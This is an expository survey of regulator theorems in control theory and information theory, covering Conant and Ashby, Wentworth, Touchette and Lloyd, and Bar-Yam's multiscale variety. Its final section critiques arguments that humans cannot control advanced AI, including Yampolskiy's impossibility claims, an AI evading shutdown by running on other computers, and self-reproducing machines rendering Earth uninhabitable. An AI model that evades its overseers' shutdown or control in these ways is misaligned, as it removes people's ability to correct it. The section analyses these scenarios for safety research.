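Conant and Ashby considered three tests of success: every outcome is acceptable, the average squared error is small, or the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is small. They chose entropy because it works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as the table allows. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state.

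The one-degree water bath shows why. Suppose the three flask conditions are equally likely, and a technician heats the bath to offset a cold flask and leaves it off when there is no flask. When the flask is hot, the technician tosses a coin to decide whether to cool by one degree or do nothing. The water ends at 37 °C five times in six and at 38 °C one time in six, an entropy of 0.65 bits. Since 37 is already the more common outcome, moving probability from 38 to 37 makes the distribution more lopsided, which always lowers entropy. If the technician always cools when the flask is hot, the entropy falls to zero. The same argument applies to any random choice that can lead to two different outcomes, so an optimal regulator never makes one.

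The regulator can still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome. If the bath has two identical heaters, the technician can toss a coin to choose between them without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without this random choice, each state has exactly one response, so the regulator is a mapping from states to responses.

Conant and Ashby had more trouble defining a model. They considered a tabletop cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that preserves only the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that one could seemingly prove almost any claim about models by adjusting the definition. They eventually counted a regulator as a model of a system if a mapping assigns one of the regulator's responses to each of the system's states.

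### A model with nothing in it

A mapping can send every state to the same response. Suppose that the laboratory's building supplies water at exactly 37 °C, and that the bath has a button for replacing all its water:

| Disturbance | Off | Replace the water |
|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 36 | 37 |
| No flask | 37 | 37 |
| Hot flask | 38 | 37 |

A timer that always presses the button holds the bath at 37 °C whichever flask is used. It makes H(Z) zero and never chooses at random, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is also a model of the system, though nobody could learn anything about the flasks by examining it. Richens, Abel and colleagues make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and do not accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model.

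The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had got stuck on Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem, because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and does not clearly state its assumptions or conclusion. He offered his own guess at the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that the proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely copied that state from its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system was.

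Wentworth reads the proof as showing only that an optimal regulator with no needless randomness behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then responded to that state alone. It need not actually work out the state. For example, a technician who has memorised "blue label, heat by one degree" behaves the same way as one who knows that blue labels mark cold flasks and that cold flasks cool the water.

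A separate problem is that entropy does not depend on which temperature is most common. In the heater-only bath in the quiet laboratory, there is no flask at 90% of checks, a cold flask at 5% and a hot flask at 5%. A regulator that heats only for the cold flask keeps the water at 37 °C in 95% of checks and lets it reach 38 °C in the rest. One that heats unless the flask is hot gets 38 °C in 95% of checks and 37 °C in the rest. Both leave 0.29 bits of entropy, the minimum for this bath, so the theorem counts both as optimal, although only the first is useful for the cultures. Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, which is false here. They were right that dropping the assumption would not affect their conclusion, since both regulators follow a fixed rule.

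### When a regulator must store a model

Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must contain something that can fairly be called a model. In his version, information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it over from the first to the second.

Suppose a night technician watches the bath and leaves a note for a morning technician, who has no other way of finding out what happened. Overnight, either someone put in a cold flask, a draught cooled the water by the same amount, someone put in a hot flask, or nothing happened. If the morning technician only ever has to restore the bath to 37 °C, the cold flask and the draught need the same response, so three possible notes are enough. But if a supervisor sometimes asks the morning technician to remove any flask instead, the note must also distinguish a cold flask from a draught, so four are needed.

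If the night technician is unsure what happened, the note may have to include probabilities. It has to distinguish a 70% chance of a draught from a 90% chance if the best response to at least one of the supervisor's possible instructions would differ. Wentworth proves that if the instructions are varied enough that any two probability distributions differ in the best response to at least one instruction, the shortest adequate note encodes exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given what the night technician saw.

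This result assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and that storing information carries a penalty. Without the penalty, the night technician could copy out the whole log. The result also assumes that the instructions vary, so it does not apply to a thermostat with one fixed target. Wentworth measured success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, and was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would also work for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

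### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham published a more specific result in control engineering in 1976. *The Internal Model Principle*, which explains their theorem, gives the usual statement that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but notes that every word of this statement needs qualification.

A bath with a cracked lid illustrates this kind of model. Suppose the crack cools the water by 2 degrees an hour, and a thermostat set to 37 °C heats it by 4 degrees an hour for every degree it is below that temperature. The water settles at 36.5 °C, where heating and cooling balance. Doubling the thermostat's heating rate per degree halves the error but does not remove it. To hold the water at exactly 37 °C, the heater must keep supplying 2 degrees an hour when the error is zero.

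An *integrator*, a part that adds up past errors, makes this possible. Its total grows while the water is too cold and stays constant once the error is zero, so the heater can keep running at the rate the total sets. Like the leak, the integrator stays constant by itself, but it has no information about the lid, the crack or the room. If the cooling instead rose and fell with the time of day, the regulator would need a part that oscillates by itself with a 24-hour period.

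The principle applies only to a regulator that works from the error, must eventually remove it completely, and must still do so if the tank or heater differs slightly from the design. A laboratory that can tolerate 36.5 °C does not need the integrator.

Even with an integrator, a thermostat needs an error to respond to, so Conant and Ashby say that error-controlled regulation can only be partial. They contrast this with how a cow responds to a stream of ice-cold air. Its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin senses the cold and its body starts producing heat before the blood cools.

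### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefine "model" to reconcile these machines with the idea that every good regulator has a model. In their theorem, an observer assigns beliefs to the regulator's internal states, and these beliefs must change as a person's would when new readings arrive.

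A simple thermostat for a water heater might have only two internal states, "on" and "off", switching on at 36 °C and off at 38 °C. The water warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. If the water starts at 36 °C with the heater on, its temperature cycles through 36, 37, 38 and 37 °C forever. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the water is at 36 or 37 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 37 or 38 °C.

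These beliefs update correctly. A person who thought the water was at 36 or 37 °C and then saw the heater run for a minute would expect 37 or 38 °C. If the sensor then reads 38 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief for that state includes 38 °C. If it reads 37 °C, the thermostat stays "on", and the belief for that state includes both 36 and 37 °C. The person could rule out 36 °C, but the definition allows a regulator to forget information.

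Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings whenever the regulator can keep the combined state of itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits. Their proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. For each internal state, the observer lists the states of the surroundings that can occur with it. These lists update correctly as beliefs if and only if the system never leaves the listed combinations.

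The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief an observer assigns to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as evidence comes in. The timer that always replaces the water also has a trivial model. Most regulators fall somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, and the theorem does not determine where. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should begin by building a model.

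### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an AI agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals. They define a *world model* as an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This test is stricter than an observer's interpretation because the estimate has to match how the environment behaves.

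Their proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a certain button opens a door 30% of the time. A questioner asks the agent to achieve either of two goals: the door opens at most r times in the next 20 presses, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If r is 5 or less, the best choice is "more than r", and if r is 6 or more, it is "at most r". The questioner raises r until the agent's choice switches, and so learns that the probability is about 6/20 without pressing the button.

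Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Suppose that an agent reaches every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The questioner can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ at 10%, the maximum error is 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps and 0.03 if it can handle 401. For a rare event with P at one in a thousand, the maximum error with goals of 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. So an agent can meet this standard and still be badly wrong about how often a rare accident happens.

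Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all lie one step ahead needs no such model. It has to know which button is most likely to open the door, but not how likely that is. In their experiment with a simulated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it always failed completely at some of them.

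The agent has to learn because its goals vary, just as the night technician had to write a fuller note because the instructions varied. A timer can hold the bath at 37 °C by replacing the water, but it can't switch to 38 °C when someone wants that in the afternoon. We therefore learn little from the theorem about a regulator with one target, and much more about one that people can set to any target. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

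Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract these models to supervise agents that know more about their environments than the supervisors do. The method requires the supervisor to state goals in terms of the environment's states, which is easier in an environment with 20 states than in an economy.

Their proof assumed an agent that can see the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Cifuentes removed both assumptions for agents that do more than half as well as possible. Such an agent contains a model even if its sensors give the same reading in every state, because its goals refer to the real states, and it can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that an agent with goals about its own observations would not always need to know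 the underlying world.

The word "model" is still used as loosely as it was in 1970. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use "world model" for simulators, video generators and systems that predict actions, and notes that one can see a model even in a rule for choosing actions.

### What a bit of observation buys

All these theorems ask whether a regulator needs knowledge. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much it can gain from knowledge. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. The controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits of entropy, or ΔH for short. In open loop, C is independent of X, so the mutual information I(X;C) is zero. In closed loop, the bound is

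ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that a fixed action can remove. Each bit of observation can add at most one bit to this.

Touchette and Lloyd first proved the bound by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed physical system whose total entropy stays the same. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a simpler proof:

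1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller chooses some action c. On these occasions it applies one fixed action, which removes at most ΔH_open, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
2. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
3. Someone who does not know the action is, on average, at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
4. Therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) = I(X;C).

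The first step works only if ΔH_open is the most uncertainty that a fixed action can remove from any starting distribution, including those that remain after a reading. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups, an uncertainty of 2 bits. One lever tips cups 1 and 2 into tray A, cup 3 into tray B and cup 4 into tray C. Another tips cups 3 and 4 into tray A, cup 1 into tray B and cup 2 into tray C. Pulling either lever without looking leaves 1.5 bits. An operator who learns only whether the marble is in the first two cups or the last two can always send it to tray A, leaving no uncertainty.

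In this example, acting on one bit of observation removes 1.5 bits more uncertainty than acting blind. The bound still holds because ΔH_open is 1 bit, not 0.5: the first lever removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about a marble that is equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2. The limit is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 bits. A bit of observation removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty relative to ΔH_open, but the gain can be larger relative to the best blind action in the situation at hand.

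If X is the disturbance, X′ the outcome and C the response, the bound is Ashby's entropy form rearranged, with ΔH_open in place of buffering. Touchette and Lloyd extend it to actions with random results and to systems that become more disordered whatever the controller does, for which ΔH_open is negative. For example, if uncertainty about the state doubles at every step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of observation per step to stop the entropy from rising.

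They demonstrated this kind of control on the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically. From step 50 to step 150 of a simulation, small adjustments based on the current state kept the system near a point it would otherwise have left. The erratic behaviour returned as soon as the adjustments stopped.

### Reading and flipping a bit

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A controller has to make it 0, and can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller acts without reading the bit, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so ΔH_open is zero. If it reads the bit perfectly and flips every 1, the result is always 0. The controller has then used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty.

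Now suppose the reading is wrong 11% of the time. The controller leaves some 1s alone and flips some 0s, so the result is also wrong 11% of the time. That result has an entropy of 0.5 bits, so the controller has removed only 0.5 bits. The reading also carries 0.5 bits, so the controller has done as well as the bound allows. A reading that is right 89% of the time supplies only half the information of a perfect one, whether it comes from a thermometer or from a person rating an AI model's answers.

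A controller cannot always use the information it has. Suppose the bit is 1 only 10% of the time and the reading is still wrong 11% of the time. The reading now carries 0.20 bits of information. A controller that acts on the reading gets the wrong result 11% of the time, compared with 10% if it leaves the bit alone. Even when the reading is 1, the bit is slightly more likely to be 0, because false alarms outnumber true ones, so no rule for using this reading does better than leaving the bit alone.

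A controller should sometimes correct only part of the deviation it reads. Suppose the water bath's temperature varies around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and both follow a bell curve. Each reading carries 1.16 bits of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects the full deviation it reads removes only 1 bit of uncertainty, because it adds the thermometer's error to the water. Touchette and Lloyd show that correcting a smaller fraction, here 80%, uses all the information and removes 1.16 bits. This resembles Brainard's case for cautious policy, except that here the action is exact and the observation is uncertain.

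### Late readings and costly mistakes

Delay reduces the information a controller has when it acts, although neither Ashby's inequality nor Touchette and Lloyd's has a term for it. Suppose the controller reads the bit perfectly, but the bit has an 11% chance of changing before the controller can flip it. The reading is then no better than an immediate one that is wrong 11% of the time. If the bit has a second such chance to change, the reading is wrong about 20% of the time, and the controller removes only 0.29 bits. Delay also made Cybersyn's reports less informative, even if the figures were correct when the plants sent them.

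Measures of information also leave out the value of the outcome. A reading that is wrong every time carries a full bit, since someone who knew about the fault could reverse it. A controller that follows this reading turns every bit into a 1. It removes all the entropy and scores a perfect 1 on Touchette and Lloyd's measure of efficiency, yet it never produces the intended 0. Touchette and Lloyd describe reducing entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it.

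The cost of a wrong result can also change how much information is worth having. If the controller takes three independent readings of the original bit and goes with the majority, its error rate falls from 11% to 3.4%, and it removes 0.79 bits instead of 0.5. Suppose each reading costs £1. If a wrong result costs £5, one reading is best, with an average total cost of £1.55, compared with £2.50 for none and £3.17 for three. If a wrong result costs £100, three readings are better than one, at £6.36 compared with £12.

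## Matching responses to the scale of the problem, 2004 to 2022

Ashby's inequality counts every bit of response equally, regardless of how much that response can move. A thousand people who each decide separately whether to push left or right have 1,000 bits of variety between them and can deal with a thousand small obstacles in different places. But they can't shift a stranded ship, because about half of them push the wrong way. If they all push in the direction one person signals, they may shift the ship, but they then have only 1 bit of variety, and most of the small obstacles will get the wrong push.

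Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, therefore proposed that a regulator needs enough variety at every scale, where scale means the number of components that must act together. Bar-Yam used this to explain why central planning fails at many social problems. The proposal needed a definition of variety at each scale, and the definition in use at the time turned out to be flawed.

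### The complexity profile

A *complexity profile* gives a system's variety, in bits, as a function of scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines one version, C(k), as the amount of information that applies to k or more components at once.

Suppose that six porters can each lift 50 kg, and that each of them spends half the time lifting and half resting. Taken alone, each porter has 1 bit of variety. The porters may work independently, in three pairs whose members always lift together, or all in step:

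| Arrangement | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) | C(4) | C(5) | C(6) | Sum | Heaviest load they can reliably lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50 kg |
| Three pairs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100 kg |
| All in step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 300 kg |

With three pairs, 3 bits describe what all six porters are doing, and each bit applies to two people. The profile is therefore 3 bits at scales 1 and 2, and zero at larger scales. Independent porters all lift at the same moment one time in 64, but only by chance, so they can't be relied on to do it when a 300 kg load arrives.

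### What coordination costs

The sum is 6 in every row. Allen and colleagues prove the general result that the area under the profile equals the sum of the components' individual entropies, however the components depend on one another. If some components are larger than others, each one's entropy is weighted by its size. The proof works for entropy and any other measure of information that meets two conditions. A group must never have less information than a part of it, and two groups combined must have no more information than the sum of their separate amounts minus the amount in the members they share.

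The rule also assumes that each component, taken alone, behaves as it did before. If the porters work in step but lift nine times in ten, each has only 0.47 bits and the sum drops to 2.8. Adding a seventh porter or a forklift would raise the sum. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) adds in a footnote that letting people talk to each other can also raise it, because speech is a new behaviour. The rule therefore allows an organisation to become both stronger and more versatile, but not just by rearranging the people it has while each goes on behaving individually as before.

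Partial coordination is a compromise between variety at large scales and variety at the scale of the individual. Take a leader and six subordinates who each make three yes-or-no decisions, all equally likely to go either way. If the subordinates copy the leader on all three, the group's profile is 3 bits at every scale from 1 to 7. If they copy only one decision and make the other two themselves, the profile is 15 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each scale from 2 to 7. Both profiles add up to 21 bits, but the second has 12 more bits at scale 1 and 2 fewer at each larger scale.

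### How a harmless lamp lowers the profile

Bar-Yam's multi-scale law held for systems like the porters, which divide into independent blocks whose members all do the same thing. It does not always hold for this profile, because the profile can go below zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) traced such negative values to constraints that apply to a whole group but do not appear in any smaller part of it.

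Suppose that two rooms each need heat half the time, independently of each other, and that each has a heater that is on exactly when its room needs it. The profile of the heaters is 2 bits at scale 1 and zero above that. Now add a lamp that lights when exactly one heater is on. Any two of these three components are independent, but together they determine the third. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, each pair has 2 bits, and all three together still have only 2. The formula for the information that all three share adds the single entropies, subtracts those of the pairs and adds back that of the whole:

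C(3) = 3 − 6 + 2 = −1

The full profile is now 2, 2, −1. The rooms' own profile is still 2, 0, 0, because nothing in them requires a response from the lamp. At scale 3 the regulator has less variety than the rooms, even though it heats both of them perfectly. Under a law that required at least as much variety at every scale, it would wrongly count as inadequate.

### A law that holds at every scale

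Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam solved this in 2022 with a different profile. They pair each component xᵢ of the regulator with a variable yᵢ, which lists the conditions that need different responses from that component. For a heater, yᵢ is whether its room needs heat. The regulator *matches* its environment if

H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every i

so that anyone who knew what a component was doing could work out which condition it faced. This is stricter than Ashby's requirement, which applies only to the regulator as a whole.

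The profile comes from cutting the system into two parts, then cutting one of those parts in two, and so on until every component is separate. C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. For each larger n, C(n) is the mutual information between the two parts separated by the cut that brings the total to n parts. These values can't be negative, and they again add up to the sum of the individual entropies. The heaters and lamp now have a profile of 2, 1, 0 whichever component is cut off first.

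The law is that if a regulator matches its environment, then C(n) for the regulator is at least C(n) for the environment at every n, provided that the same cuts divide both. For n = 1 this is Ashby's original comparison of total variety. For larger n, the main step of the proof concerns two parts of the regulator, A₁ and A₂, and the corresponding parts of the environment, B₁ and B₂. If A₁ determines B₁ and A₂ determines B₂, then

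I(A₁;A₂) ≥ I(B₁;B₂)

Because A₁ determines B₁, someone who knows A₁ can predict B₂ at least as well as someone who knows only B₁. A₂ also determines B₂, so any information about B₂ is information about A₂. For example, if two rooms always need heat at the same time, their heaters must act at the same time.

The profile depends on the choice of cuts. If the first cut splits each of the three pairs of porters, the profile is 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, as in the table. If the first two cuts separate the pairs from one another, it is 3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, although no four porters act together. So n measures scale in the ordinary sense only if the cuts go through groups that act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam recommend cutting between parts that share a lot of information, but the law holds for every sequence of cuts, and a regulator that fails under any one sequence does not match its environment.

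Their 2019 introduction gives an example where this is useful. Four people can each lift 100 pounds, and two couches weigh 200 pounds each. Ann can coordinate only with Ben, and Cara only with Dev, but Ann and Cara are at one couch and Ben and Dev are at the other. Each couch has to go up or down at its own unpredictable times. The people and the couches both have 2 bits of variety, and both involve coordination in pairs. Separating Ann and Dev from Ben and Cara reveals no problem, since the two sides share 2 bits for both the people and the couches. But separating Ann and Ben from Cara and Dev gives 0 shared bits for the people and 2 for the couches, so this team can't do the job.

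Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam state the law for a complete match, but the same reasoning gives a limit for partial regulation. The sum of H(yᵢ|xᵢ), the uncertainty that each component's behaviour leaves about the condition it faces, can't be less than the regulator's shortfall at any n. For the couches, this sum is at least 2 bits. If Ann and Ben both follow the needs of Ann's couch, and Cara and Dev both follow the needs of Dev's couch, then Ann and Dev are always right. Ben and Cara are right only half the time, by chance, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each of them.

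Passing the test does not show that a system responds correctly, because a heater that is on whenever its room is warm and off whenever the room is cold also meets the definition of a match. The definition also leaves out what causes responses to be coordinated. Two unconnected thermostats will act in step if their rooms get cold at the same time, so a need for coordinated responses does not by itself show a need for central command.

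### Profiles of armies, magnets and traffic lights

In *Special Operations Forces*, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) use complexity profiles to assess when a country should send small specialist units instead of its regular army. They compare the army to muscles, whose fibres contract together to produce a large force, and the specialists to the immune system, whose cells act separately on small local threats. Muscles can't remove a bacterium without destroying healthy tissue, and Norman and Bar-Yam argue that the invasion of Iraq similarly disrupted normal life and gave terrorist networks room to grow. They conclude that specialist units need training in local languages and cultures, a long-term presence, and freedom to make their own decisions.

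The paper illustrates the idea but contains no measurements. Its profiles are three sketched curves, without numbers, for imaginary systems. Norman and Bar-Yam do not count the local situations that need different responses, or compare units that had more freedom with units that had less. They also wrote six years before Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's proof, when the multi-scale law was known to hold only for independent blocks, an assumption that fits a village or an army poorly.

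Norman and Bar-Yam's case for local decisions depends on how much headquarters can learn and how quickly it can reply, as with Ashby's general and his signallers. To measure this, a researcher could sort a year of incidents by the response each one needed, then estimate how much information about them reached headquarters in time. Norman and Bar-Yam also warn that autonomy brings risks such as rogue operators, which they compare to autoimmune disease. A profile can't show whether the gain from autonomy is worth those risks.

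Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam acknowledge that they did not precisely calculate any of the profiles in their social examples, which include armies, health care and the eurozone. They argue that rough estimates are enough when a mismatch is large. This is reasonable for the eurozone, where a single monetary policy cannot vary from country to country, but the mismatch there is obvious without a profile.

Physicists have calculated profiles for simple models. In *Multiscale complexity of two-dimensional Ising systems with short-range, ferromagnetic interactions*, Al-Azki and Baccetti (2025) applied the earlier definition to a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They found structure at many scales only near the critical temperature, where the magnets begin to line up in large groups. In general, that definition requires calculating the entropy of every subset of components,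 and thirty components have more than a billion subsets. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's profile requires only one calculation per cut. Both require the probabilities of the system's joint states. Physicists can derive these for a model magnet, but nobody has them for a village.

Traffic lights are a rare case in which researchers measured both a regulator and its environment. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, reports that lights which adjust to passing traffic had greater complexity than the traffic at almost every density. At the other densities, the lights performed furthest from the theoretical best. But this measure of complexity multiplies disorder by order, so lights that changed completely at random would score zero despite having the greatest variety. The result supports a link between that measure and performance, but does not test the multi-scale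 law.

### Central rules and local regulators

A central rule can work perfectly against one large disturbance but poorly against many small ones. Suppose a master switch turns six heaters on or off together. On a night that chills every room, it works as well as six separate thermostats. But if each room needs heat half the time, independently of the others, even an operator who knows exactly what every room needs can do no better than follow the majority. The switch then suits 3.9 of the six rooms on average, compared with three if the operator sets it without checking the rooms.

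Health care involves both large-scale and small-scale problems. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that vaccination means doing the same thing for nearly everyone, which suits a large central organisation, while caring for individual patients requires many different local decisions. The best arrangement therefore depends on the task, and a health service that does both needs variety at both scales.

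Six thermostats would heat every room correctly, but they can fail together. Suppose each heater draws 2 kilowatts and the building's circuit can supply 10. If the rooms' needs are independent, all six heaters are on together only one time in 64. On a cold night they all come on, the fuse blows and every room goes cold, although each thermostat responded correctly to its own room. More accurate thermostats would not help, because none of them responds to the total load. A timer that switches off a different heater every ten minutes would keep the load at 10 kilowatts, but each room would lose a sixth of its heating on the coldest nights.

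Shared faults have a similar effect. If each thermostat has a 1% chance of failing on a given night, independently of the others, the chance that all six fail is one in a trillion. If they all depend on the same sensor, which has a 1% chance of failing, the chance is one in a hundred.

Connecting regulators can also make small failures rarer and large ones more likely. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine a hundred ladders that each have a one in ten chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, the chance that they all fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Someone who recorded only how often individual ladders fall would see an improvement and miss the added risk.

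## Arguments that the law limits control of advanced AI, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 several writers have cited Ashby's work as evidence that people will be unable to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In their arguments the human overseers are the regulator, and the harmful things an AI might do are the disturbances. They tend to argue that because an AI is more complex than its overseers, the overseers cannot control it. Ashby's law alone does not justify this inference, because the variety a regulator needs depends on how many disturbances require different responses, not on the complexity of the system that produces them.

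### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself, and he asked for 100% certainty of both safety and control. His evidence includes impossibility results from a dozen fields, and he draws two arguments from Ashby. One is about models:

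1. An effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
2. People cannot model a superintelligence.
3. Therefore people cannot regulate one.

The other is about variety:

1. The world confronts a superintelligence with almost endless possibilities.
2. To act safely in all of them it needs requisite variety, which only a creator of new general knowledge can have.
3. Nobody can limit what such a system produces without removing variety that it needs.
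4. Therefore a superintelligence with enough variety to be safe is uncontrollable.

The argument about models uses "model" in two senses. By Conant and Ashby's definition, even a timer that always replaces the water is a model of the bath. Someone who cannot predict a superintelligence's next move may still be able to cut its power. That might fail, for instance because the AI also runs on other computers, but Conant and Ashby's theorem has no bearing on whether it does.

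The argument about variety is weakest at its third premise, because a limit removes needed variety only if it rules out a response that some situation calls for. A chess program can play more different games than anyone could list without ever making an illegal move. Harm is much harder to define than an illegal move, but that is a problem of writing the rule, which more variety in the overseers' responses would not solve.

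Yampolskiy also describes a paradox in which someone orders an AI to "Disobey!" Obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but not that a machine will ignore the order to stop.

Yampolskiy's argument depends mainly on demanding certainty. He quotes Ashby's point that an error-controlled regulator can never be perfect, which is equally true of a household thermostat. He accepts that people may find a compromise in which an AI is very useful and poses only a limited risk, but he thinks this is not good enough when extinction is possible, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety". However, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten risk, so partial regulation can still be worth having.

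### Overseers who fall behind

A milder argument, which people interested in AI safety have discussed online, gives the overseers every advantage. The AI always tells the truth, recognises every decision it is unsure about, and asks a team of people what to do. As the system grows, one of four things may happen:

- The questions multiply until the team cannot answer them all, and people lose control even though the AI wants them to keep it.
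- People increase their own mental capacity fast enough to keep up.
- The system grows, but the number of important questions per day stays about the same.
- People eventually give the AI all the guidance it needs, and the questions stop.

Suppose the team can answer 200 questions a day, and the AI raises 50 a day at first and doubles that number every month. The team reaches its limit after two months, and a month later it leaves half the questions unanswered. After a year, it would take 1,024 such teams to keep up. If every question needs its own answer, the law rules out complete regulation by one team.

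But the law does not predict that the questions will double. For example, a ship's bridge sends the engine room one of nine speeds whether the ship carries a hundred containers or ten thousand. If the questions stop, the AI resembles Ashby's thermostat, whose designer chose a rule once and left the machine to follow it. Whether people could choose such a rule for an advanced AI depends on how much information it takes to specify what they want. If that takes as much information as a full description of a human brain, the AI might have to consult a simulated person before each major decision.

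### Effects that nobody tracks

Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, set out an argument by Ellen's mentor Forrest Landry. It concerns AI that maintains and reproduces its own hardware without human help:

1. To control the effects of such a system, something has to detect, model and correct them.
2. The system's parts affect their surroundings in far more ways than any control system can track.
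3. Some of the untracked effects help the parts to last or multiply, so these effects become more common.
4. Machines need conditions that people could not survive.
5. Therefore the machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals their designers gave them.

*Limits to Control* describes a proposed field of research into such arguments. It uses "long term" to mean hundreds of years in practice and "safety" to mean only that people can survive. *Designing for perpetual control* calls the claimed shortfall a "control inequality". It proposes that if other researchers verify the result, society should move resources from control research to stopping the development of such AI.

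The second step compares the number of effects with the capacity to track them, which is not the comparison in Ashby's law. A thermostat tracks none of the water's molecules, yet it corrects for heat lost through a cracked lid that nobody has noticed. People could likewise monitor the oxygen in the air without tracing every machine that changes it. Ellen grants that temperature and pressure are controllable, but believes that countless other conditions matter too. The conclusion depends on whether one of those conditions will drift out of range and either go unnoticed or be impossible to correct.

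A reader commenting on *The Control Problem* asked why the outcome was logically necessary, given that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the argument is about the unplanned effects of physical parts, not what the machines decide to do. This explains why good intentions might not be enough, but not why the unplanned effects must be deadly. The argument therefore describes a possible long-term danger and is not yet an impossibility proof.

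### What people can do and what they will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives four conditions for having it. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and they need requisite variety. The goals of anyone or anything working for them must fit their own.

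Chin and colleagues divide variety into *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, and *effective variety*, what it will do. Both terms describe the means people use to reach their goals, not the AI they are worried about. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on France and Italy for incidents at other times. Sending a jet was part of its intrinsic variety at any hour, but part of its effective variety only during business hours. An AI company might similarly have an off switch that nobody on the night shift has permission to use.

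They hold that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. This agrees with his entropy form, which leaves out unused responses. But they also count a more powerful heater or a longer fire hose as greater variety. These strengthen an existing response without adding a new one, so they add no variety under Ashby's formula.

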